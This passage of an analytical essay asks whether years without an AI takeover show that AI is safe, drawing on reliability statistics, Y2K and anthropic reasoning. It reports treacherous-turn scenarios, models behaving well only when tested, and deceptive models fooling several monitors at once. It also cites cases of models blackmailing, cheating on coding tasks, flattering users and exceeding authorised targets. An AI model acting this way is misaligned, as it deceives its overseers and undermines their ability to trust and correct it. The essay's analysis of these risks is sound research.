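The initial probability that the risk is zero has to come from something other than the record. Engineers sometimes have grounds for such a probability, which Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call the "probability of perfection" in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Careful design and proof are reasons to think a program may contain no faults at all, but they don't show that its failure rate is below some particular small number. For takeover, the grounds would have to be something like Steven Pinker's argument that intelligence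 brings no wish to dominate. Someone who finds that argument convincing can start with a high probability of zero risk and become more confident each year without a takeover. Someone who believes the threshold hypothesis agrees that the risk from systems so far has been close to zero, but isn't reassured by it.

### What reliability engineers concluded

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an engineer could conclude from a test with no failures.

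They found that if she starts with no view about the failure rate, after a failure-free period the system has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failure. This matches the result in the conversations example, but for continuous time. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, she would first need to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

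An engineer can reach higher confidence by starting with a favourable opinion of the system, but then most of her confidence comes from that opinion. In one example, she wants a 50% probability that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but she can test it for only a thousand. Even if it passes the test without a failure, she needs to have started with a probability of about 46%, because the test adds only about four percentage points.

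Repairing faults helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The developers had already found the faults that showed up often, and the rarer ones took longer and longer to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

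In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long a test would take. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested one copy, they could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the expected wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure stays constant. They noted that if it changes over time, engineers need even more testing, because they have to measure the rate separately at each point of interest.

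Ordinary products can build up the required operating time because many copies run at once. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex systems have been shown to be very reliable by large numbers of copies in service. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A takeover, however, is a hazard to society as a whole, and there is only one society to observe, so a million more copies of a chatbot don't add a million more years of observation.

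Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic, and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a program that handles only one input a month in service, but that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need just 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. This works because the testers can generate the relevant inputs at will. Nobody can test an AI on thousands of opportunities for takeover in a fortnight and be sure that the tests resemble real opportunities.

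Littlewood and Strigini raised a version of that concern when they returned to the subject in 2011. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test set-up. They still thought their basic message was right. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

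Self-driving cars are the most familiar example of the problem. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) repeats the figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

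At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate some 200 times that of human drivers, so it was too short to show that the cars were far safer than people, even if they were.

A perfect record is also the easiest case to calculate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, to measure the cars' death rate to within 20% if it were close to the human rate. Showing with reasonable certainty that the cars were 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles. Lesser harms are much quicker to measure because they are common. For injuries, 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

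Regulators can eventually measure how often cars kill people, because society can survive the deaths that occur while the miles build up. They can compare death rates, order changes and start counting again. The first AI takeover would end the count, so any estimate of the risk from the track record has to be based on zero takeovers.

The engineers concluded only that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could prove the systems safe enough, not that the systems were dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system with separate, independent safety mechanisms, so that no single computer had to be nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked.

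### The hazards that the record makes implausible

The standard for airliners is extremely strict, and a takeover forecast doesn't have to meet it. Someone who claims that today's AI systems are very likely to take over soon is claiming a high hazard rate, and even a few years without a takeover can be strong evidence against that. The table gives the chance of a clean record at several constant hazard rates, and the cumulative risk at each rate over the next fifty years.

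| Hazard per year | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance of a takeover in the next fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 32% | 6% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 99% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 92% |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99% | 5% |

Anyone who in late 2022 gave chatbots and their close successors a 50% chance of taking over each year should by now have almost entirely abandoned that view, unless they had overwhelming reasons for it. If ten years is the right period to count, a constant 25% annual risk is also doubtful. At 5% a year, a decade without a takeover was more likely than not, and at 1% it was very likely. But a 1% annual risk that continued for fifty years would still mean a 39% chance of an irreversible loss of control.

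Premise 2 therefore holds for one kind of danger, a high and constant hazard from systems like those already in use. People who fear that ChatGPT in its present form is about to seize power can take real comfort from the years in which it hasn't. How much those years should reassure them about later systems depends on how closely those systems resemble today's.

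## Whether earlier machines are a guide to later ones

Premise 3 of the reassuring argument is that later AI systems will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter. Every forecast from past experience needs an assumption of this kind, and the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can prove it. The sun has risen every day so far, but it doesn't follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. Pointing out that nature has always been regular doesn't help, because past regularity is evidence about tomorrow only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past.

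Hume's problem of induction applies to predictions about bread and bridges as much as to predictions about chatbots, so it is no special reason to distrust AI. People who rely on bridges can't dismiss AI's record merely because it is in the past. They need a specific reason to expect the pattern to change.

### What Russell's chicken got wrong

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell observed that domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them. A chicken finds this expectation confirmed every day until the man who feeds it wrings its neck. Russell concluded that the chicken needed a subtler idea of how regular nature is.

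Suppose the farmer feeds a chicken every day for 99 days and kills it on the hundredth. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chicken's estimated chance of being fed again is 2/3 on the second morning, after one feeding. The estimate rises with each feeding and is highest, at 100/101 or about 99%, on the morning of the day the chicken is killed.

The sum is correct, but it is a mistake to treat the days as interchangeable samples. The chicken gets heavier each day, and the farmer is waiting for it to reach a certain weight. The food that the chicken counts as evidence of safety makes it gain that weight and so brings its death closer.

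Statisticians call the missing property exchangeability, and Laplace's rule works only for results that have it. Results are exchangeable for a person if she gives the same results the same probability in any order. With the marbles, red-white-white is as likely as white-white-red. Someone who knows the farm would not treat the chicken's days this way, because the chicken will almost certainly die on day 100 rather than on day 3.

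The chicken also based its forecast on the wrong reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. It used the days of its own life, but the fates of earlier chickens that had reached full weight would have been a smaller and much more useful class. To know that, it would have had to understand why the farmer was feeding it. A pet hen could have exactly the same record of meals on its hundredth day and live for years, so the story is not evidence that a long good record usually ends badly.

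No earlier group of machines is similar enough to AI to show how it will turn out. GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, belongs to several classes: machines in general, along with Unimate and the washing machine; technologies that spread through a whole economy, like electricity; and the very few things that can do much of their makers' intellectual work. These classes suggest different forecasts, and choosing between them requires an account of what would cause a takeover.

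### A machine with a reason to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI could build up a good safety record before a disaster, as in the chicken's case. In his scenario, AI systems come to operate trains, cars and military vehicles. Some have accidents, such as a driverless lorry that crashes into oncoming traffic. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in a sealed environment, and it cooperates more reliably as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to explain away a history of false alarms, a clear safety trend and excellent test results. The researchers release the system, with disastrous results.

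Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a case in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. A system whose goals conflict with its makers' would lose by revealing the conflict early, because its makers would switch it off or retrain it. As such a system became more intelligent, it would behave better at first but be more dangerous later.

A turn of this kind needn't start with a plan to deceive, because a new ability can change what the same goal leads to. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably.

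*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, centres on a threshold in AI's power. Before the threshold, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, but after it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before the threshold, yet the methods have to work after it on the first try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote the main passage in a hostile reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect slow progress to help much. They compare AI to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grew.

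A recent result fits the safety trend in Bostrom's story. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions allow. OpenAI designed the test after one of the security incidents of 2026. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures. Even if they are accurate, they don't favour either side, because someone who thinks AI is becoming safer and someone who fears a treacherous turn would both have predicted them.

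Researchers have found that AI models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. This makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misuse power if it could. Suppose also that such a model would misbehave in one test out of ten if it couldn't tell tests from real use, while a harmless model would pass every time. Fifty tests without misbehaviour would then bring her estimate below 0.1%. But if the dangerous model recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only one test in a hundred, and fifty passes would leave her estimate at about 6%. If it recognised every test, her estimate would stay at 10% however many tests she ran.

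Good conduct in ordinary use has a similar weakness as evidence. A chatbot cannot gain power by helping badly with a job application, so it is about equally likely to help well whether or not it would take a chance to gain power.

John Danaher, a lecturer in law, saw a problem with this reasoning. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compares Bostrom to religious philosophers who deny that seemingly pointless suffering counts against God's existence, because God may have reasons that people can't grasp. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom likewise denies that seemingly good behaviour counts in an AI's favour, because the AI may be behaving well only as part of a longer-term plan. Danaher points out that if an AI might even hide how intelligent it is, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could already be biding its time.

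Danaher sees two ways to respond and doesn't choose between them. People could say that the treacherous turn is just Hume's doubt about the sunrise, applied only to AI, and ignore it as they ignore Hume's doubt in daily life. Or they could accept that nobody can tell how a superintelligence would reason, and conclude that they should be even more worried than Bostrom is and perhaps stop AI research altogether.

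The comparison with Hume succeeds against anyone who claims that good behaviour is never evidence. But Hume gave no specific reason why the sun might stop rising, whereas Bostrom gives one why a machine's good behaviour might end, which is that the machine may be behaving well as part of a long deception. This reason applies to some machines much more than to others. Engineers in 2015 could tell from a self-driving car's design, regardless of its driving record, that it had no means of planning such a deception. Good behaviour gradually becomes weaker evidence as systems get better at recognising tests and planning ahead.

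### Correction through use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, that earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet are a guide to AI. They say a technology changes society when organisations adopt it for important work, which happens long after its invention. Electric motors did little for productivity until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

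Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate when its makers checked it, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed.

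Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to catch dangerous systems early. An AI would have to do well at lower-stakes tasks long before anyone trusted it with highly consequential decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This answers the fear of a machine that follows instructions too literally, but it is a weaker answer to Bostrom, whose machine passes the early trials because it understands them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect whatever a deceptive system might attack. These are all safeguards, so the argument for premise 3 then depends on premise 4, that the record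 isn't due to safeguards that may fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge two further limits to their essay. They leave out military AI, which *Superintelligence Strategy* describes as one of the most worrying routes to a gradual handover. They also describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but say they don't know what comes after it, so even on their view, earlier machines are a guide only up to some point.

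Their forecast of slow adoption can at least be checked. In 2025 they knew of no consequential task in which AI use had spread rapidly, and they named the speed of adoption as a figure to watch. Use of OpenAI's agent Codex has since spread fast, but a programmer can usually inspect and undo its work, so this isn't clearly the kind of high-stakes use they meant. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the forecast and five of their other claims, including that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems without also making sure the systems have the right goals.

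AI could become dangerous quickly even if it changes the economy slowly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal. He fears cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argues that AI's emergent abilities, which nobody designed, make it fundamentally different from earlier technologies. The critic wants to restrict what companies may release, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient. So a person can accept earlier technologies as a guide to AI's effects on jobs and productivity, but reject them as a guide to the risk of catastrophe.

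Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, expects gradual change for different reasons and on a much shorter timescale. In 2018 he made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even the change he calls gradual would be extraordinarily fast. But it would leave time for weaker systems to cause smaller failures before stronger ones could cause an irreversible one. Christiano takes the risk of takeover seriously and doesn't claim that gradual change guarantees safety.

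Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that cars and planes became safe because engineers built them, watched them fail and improved them, and that OpenAI used the same process to make its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They see no sharp line between a powerless AI and one that could defeat humanity. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but still can't take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

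The middle range is useful only if the important problems become visible there. In a passage that Danaher discusses, Bostrom allowed for a brief moment when an AI is able to deceive but hasn't yet realised that it should hide this ability. If abilities grow gradually, that moment could last for years, and testers could catch many clumsy deceptions before any skilful ones. But if developers train away only the deceptions they catch, the model's remaining deceptions may be harder to find. Danger could also still rise suddenly even if ability grows smoothly.

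### Whether anything could count against a threshold

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with such a plot, but without specific evidence the suspicion is implausible.

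People trust a colleague's baking because they know of countless colleagues who shared food and hardly any who poisoned it. Nobody has comparable experience of machines that could overpower people, and the dispute is over whether today's chatbots belong in the same reference class as those machines.

The objection is partly right. Years without a takeover before a threshold is reached can't lower the probability that the threshold exists, and someone who keeps moving the threshold further off can hold the view for ever. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily companies would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, and claimed afterwards that their theory had always been compatible with both. A theory deserves little credit for explaining events it didn't predict.

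Still, a claim can be testable even if a quiet period doesn't test it. A doctor may tell a healthy twenty-year-old that he carries the mutation for Huntington's disease, whose symptoms usually appear in middle age. His good health is no evidence against the diagnosis, but a second genetic test could show that it was wrong.

If the threshold view is right, some weaker systems should show goals that their makers didn't intend, good behaviour that depends on who is watching, and resistance to changes in their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think fit, which Barnett and colleagues reproduce. They include blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect such behaviour if AI systems had alien drives, but not if AI were easy to make nice.

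Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human faults, not alien ones, and that they are rare. This is a good reply to the claim about alien drives, since human-like drives would explain these behaviours at least as well. It is a weaker argument that AI is safe. One reader commented under the essay that a single human who became superintelligent could also cause disaster, just by having selfish preferences. The risk of takeover depends more on whether such faults become rarer as systems grow more capable and, if they do, whether that is because developers have removed the cause or because the models have learned when to hide them.

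Some findings could count against the threshold view before models reach any threshold. Researchers might learn to identify a model's goals from its internal workings and find no hidden goals as models became more capable. Models might also repeatedly pass up real opportunities to gain power when they had no sign of being watched. People who hold the view should say in advance how far such findings would lower their estimates of takeover risk.

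The continuity view should be held to the same standard. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They found it strange that readers moved towards their position out of disappointment with GPT-5, since one product reveals little about the course of a technology. They are right about that, but a forecast about decades is also hard to refute in a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they made some more specific predictions, including that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did do better at either, their claim that humans with AI tools can keep up with AI would be harder to defend. Even if both predictions hold, a takeover could still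 happen by a route that needs neither skill.

### How much of the record comes from comparable machines

AI models have changed a great deal since the first consumer chatbots. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 250 times GPT-4's figure, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

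*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports how long a task the model can manage without writing out its reasoning. The best estimate is about 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy to give a precise answer. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. These figures aren't comparable with METR's, but they are relevant to the treacherous turn because developers can check written reasoning for signs of deception, and a model that needs less of it gives them less to check.

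Astra also made a large jump on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions six months later. A high score doesn't show that a model could take over anything, but it makes it harder to treat a month without a takeover in 2023 as equivalent to one in 2026.

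ChatGPT's first 48 months end on 30 November 2026. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 45 months in, so someone who counts only machines of Astra's ability has about three months of evidence. If the risk of a takeover were 10% a year, the chance of three months without one would be 97%, so that evidence barely helps to distinguish a high risk from a low one.

Astra has a good deal in common with earlier chatbots, so ignoring the first 45 months entirely would be too strict. Statisticians sometimes discount old data instead by counting each old observation as a fraction of a new one. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the yearly hazard from systems like Astra for several discounts.

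| Weight of each earlier month | Months of evidence | Upper bound on yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 53% |
| 1/2 | 25.5 | 76% |
| 1/10 | 7.5 | 99% |
| 0 | 3 | over 99.9% |

These are upper bounds. The right weight for the earlier months depends on what makes AI dangerous. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the danger depends mainly on how organisations adopt AI can give those months a weight close to 1. Someone who agrees with Bostrom should give almost no weight to months in which no system could have gained by turning on people. She should also discount Astra's three months, unless she thinks Astra could have gained by doing so.

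## Safeguards and survivorship as explanations of the record

The table above discounts old data but still counts the quiet months as evidence of low danger. Premise 4 of the reassuring argument rules out two other explanations for those months: safeguards that may fail, and a bias in what people can observe.

### Danger multiplied by failure

For a disaster to happen, a dangerous situation has to arise and the safeguards against it have to fail. If dangerous situations arise d times a year on average, and the safeguards fail with probability f each time, the expected number of disasters a year is

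d × f

Suppose a town has had one serious flood in a hundred years. The river may rise to a dangerous height every year behind a wall that fails 1% of the time, or it may rise that high only once a century in a town with no wall. The chance of a flood in any given year is 1% in both cases, so the number of floods is evidence about that overall chance but not about how often the river rises or whether a wall is holding it back.

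A clean record is just as ambiguous. Ten years without a flood have about a 90% chance in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record can't help anyone decide between the two. Ten years without a takeover place an upper bound of 26% a year on the hazard of takeover, but that hazard is the product of how often dangerous situations arise and how often people fail to stop them. The bound is therefore compatible with a dangerous situation arising every year and people stopping it about three times in four.

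The difference matters for the future. If the wall decays until it fails 10% of the time, the town behind it can expect a flood every ten years. A town that never had a wall can't become less safe in this way. Safeguards also have to improve if danger becomes more frequent. Suppose there is one dangerous situation in the first year and the number doubles every year, while safeguards still fail 1% of the time. There is a 53% chance that the first six years pass without a disaster. In the seventh year there are 64 dangerous situations, and the chance of at least one disaster in that year alone is 47%.

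To find out which kind of town they live in, people need evidence other than their own flood record, such as how high the river rises against the wall or whether a similar town without a wall floods. People had both kinds of evidence after the scare over the year 2000 computer bug.

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs could read "00" as 1900. By the mid-1990s this code was widespread, and many people expected computers to fail together on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies checked and rewrote millions of lines of it, and nothing serious happened when the date came. Estimates of the worldwide cost of this work range from around $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson*, to as much as $500 billion, in Quiggin (2004), *The Y2K scare*.

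One reading is that the Y2K repairs worked. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of mostly short-lived problems, including delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system. The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion, and the committee judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary.

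The other reading is that people had overstated the threat. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had said so in print before the date, argues that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. He would have preferred "fix on failure" for most systems, waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it.

His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the bug. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around the new year. Little went wrong in any of these places. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* reports that Russia, China and small African nations also spent little and had few problems.

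This comparison is strong evidence because both sides had made predictions. According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee expected in March 1999 that the most serious effects would be abroad, and was particularly concerned about Russian nuclear power and missile systems. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that sceptics predicted that same year that even countries that had done almost nothing would be fine. Suppose a reader initially gave the two readings even odds, and thought unprepared countries had a 20% chance of a quiet new year under the repair reading and a 90% chance under the overstatement reading. Since the new year was quiet in those countries, she should now give the repair reading a probability of about 18%.

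The committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders knew little about how far other countries depended on computers, and that late starters had learned from the leaders and made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. It also suggested that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that backup plans had worked better than expected. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries relied less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed, though this explains the calm in small African states better than the calm in Italy. If these reasons raise the 20% to 50%, the reader's final probability for the repair reading is 36% instead of 18%. They weaken Quiggin's evidence but don't reverse it, and the committee offered its own reasons only after its forecast had failed.

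Y2K seemed to cause few problems partly because some were never officially reported. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People might hide a faulty payroll out of embarrassment, but they could hardly hide the collapse of a national power grid.

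Other evidence came from inspecting the machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. These tests measured the danger directly, and the committee that defended the spending reported the result. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) examined the systems of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University, which Anderson considered a broad sample of small and medium-sized organisations. It was published under the subtitle "Reasons not to Panic" three weeks before 1 January 2000.

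The faults were real, however. In surveys taken before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had problems with the bug. The public had heard of almost none of these problems because companies fixed them quickly. The surveys are evidence against a hoax, but the quick repairs also suggest that fixing systems only after they failed would often have been enough.

Quiggin goes too far in one of his arguments. The Gartner group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999 and the rest in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so he thought the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But by the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an average of about three, which would imply between five and six in 2000. Many organisations had also made their repairs by then, so safeguards could partly explain the lack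 of reported failures in 1999.

The view that the danger was overstated is convincing for embedded chips and small organisations. It is less convincing for large American banks and government payment systems, which depended heavily on dates and were all repaired, so there are no unrepaired ones to compare them with.

### Safety work or lack of ability

Safety work could explain why no AI takeover has happened. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, test them before release and monitor their use, and in 2026 they paused training and withheld models. Another possible explanation is that today's systems could not take over even if no one tried to stop them.

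As with the bug, it helps to look at cases without safeguards. Early factory arms and chess programs had no safeguards against a takeover and didn't need any, so lack of ability explains why there was no takeover in the first several decades. More recently, some developers have published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. No such model has taken over. But developers usually keep their most capable models to themselves, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one with countries that had few computers. It is good evidence that the published models don't need safeguards to prevent a takeover, but weak evidence about whether the most capable models do.

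Testers can turn off the strongest models' safeguards to see how the models behave without them. In the OpenAI test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target when run without its usual safeguards. If models rarely do this in ordinary use, safeguards may be a large part of the reason, although ordinary tasks are also less likely to lead to this behaviour than the difficult or impossible ones in that test. Going beyond a target is far less serious than taking over, so the result doesn't show that safeguards have already prevented a takeover.

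AI systems' inability to take over therefore seems the better explanation for the absence of takeovers so far, while safety work probably explains the absence of some lesser incidents. Evidence that the year 2000 bug posed little danger was permanently reassuring because the date could not return. AI systems, however, are becoming more capable, so their inability to take over may not last.

More capable systems could raise both parts of the product, by creating dangerous situations more often and by getting past safeguards more easily. Adding safeguards helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. If any model that can deceive one can also deceive the other, both will fail once in 100 times, so the second safeguard adds no protection.

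The record would justify lasting confidence if there has been no takeover because AI systems don't acquire goals that conflict with human interests, as Steven Pinker expects. But effective safeguards or insufficient ability would have produced the same record. People can find out which explanation is right only by examining the systems, as engineers examined the chips.

### The anthropic shadow

Premise 4 could also fail because only survivors keep records. If an event kills everyone, no historian is left to write it down, so every historian finds a past without such events, however common they are. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title term for the part of history that people can't observe because they would not have survived it.

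Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist today, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues take the example of a giant volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, the formula gives survivors a 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, chance of finding an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 1 in 2. They conclude that people who judge the danger by their own past will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

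The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to Hut and Rees's 1983 argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with more energy than any collider for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. They object that nobody would be here to notice if the rays had destroyed the Earth.

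They include AI among man-made risks but focus on natural ones. Extended to AI, their reasoning would imply that the absence of a takeover that kills everyone is no evidence about how likely one is, since people could never have observed anything else.

### Why survival still counts

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations, and Jill, who studies Earth from Mars and would be alive whatever happened there. Jill sees that no eruption has ended life on Earth and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts, although he could not have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas holds that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on the evidence they might have had, so Jack should draw the same conclusion as Jill.

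The algebra supports him. Suppose there have been n periods, with eruptions in k of them, and humanity has survived them all. The probability of that particular history is

(PQ)^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) = Q^k × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k)

The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so it cancels in a comparison of two values of P. The remaining formula is the one for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, so Jack can estimate P from the frequency of eruptions as he would estimate the bias of a coin. For an event that nobody could survive, k is zero and the expression becomes (1 − P)^n, which also gives the chance of four or ten quiet years.

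The factor of 5.5 is correct if Jack already knows the chance of an eruption. If that chance is one in two, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one past period in eleven. But if he doesn't know the chance and finds eruptions in two periods out of 22, he must also consider how likely humanity was to survive that long. The chance of surviving all 22 periods would be about one in 500,000 if eruptions happened in half of them, compared with about 15% if they happened in one in eleven. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and it exactly cancels the bias in what survivors find. Thomas says that Ćirković and colleagues neglected the evidence from survival.

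Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes the same point with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If he survives the first round, he should keep the same gun for the second, because surviving is evidence that he picked the safer one. A player who always keeps his gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for a player who always switches.

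Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) applies the two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers in her world. Under the self-indication assumption, she also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Taylor supposes that the Cold War carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and that the two were equally likely. For someone alive afterwards, both rules reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 1.1%.

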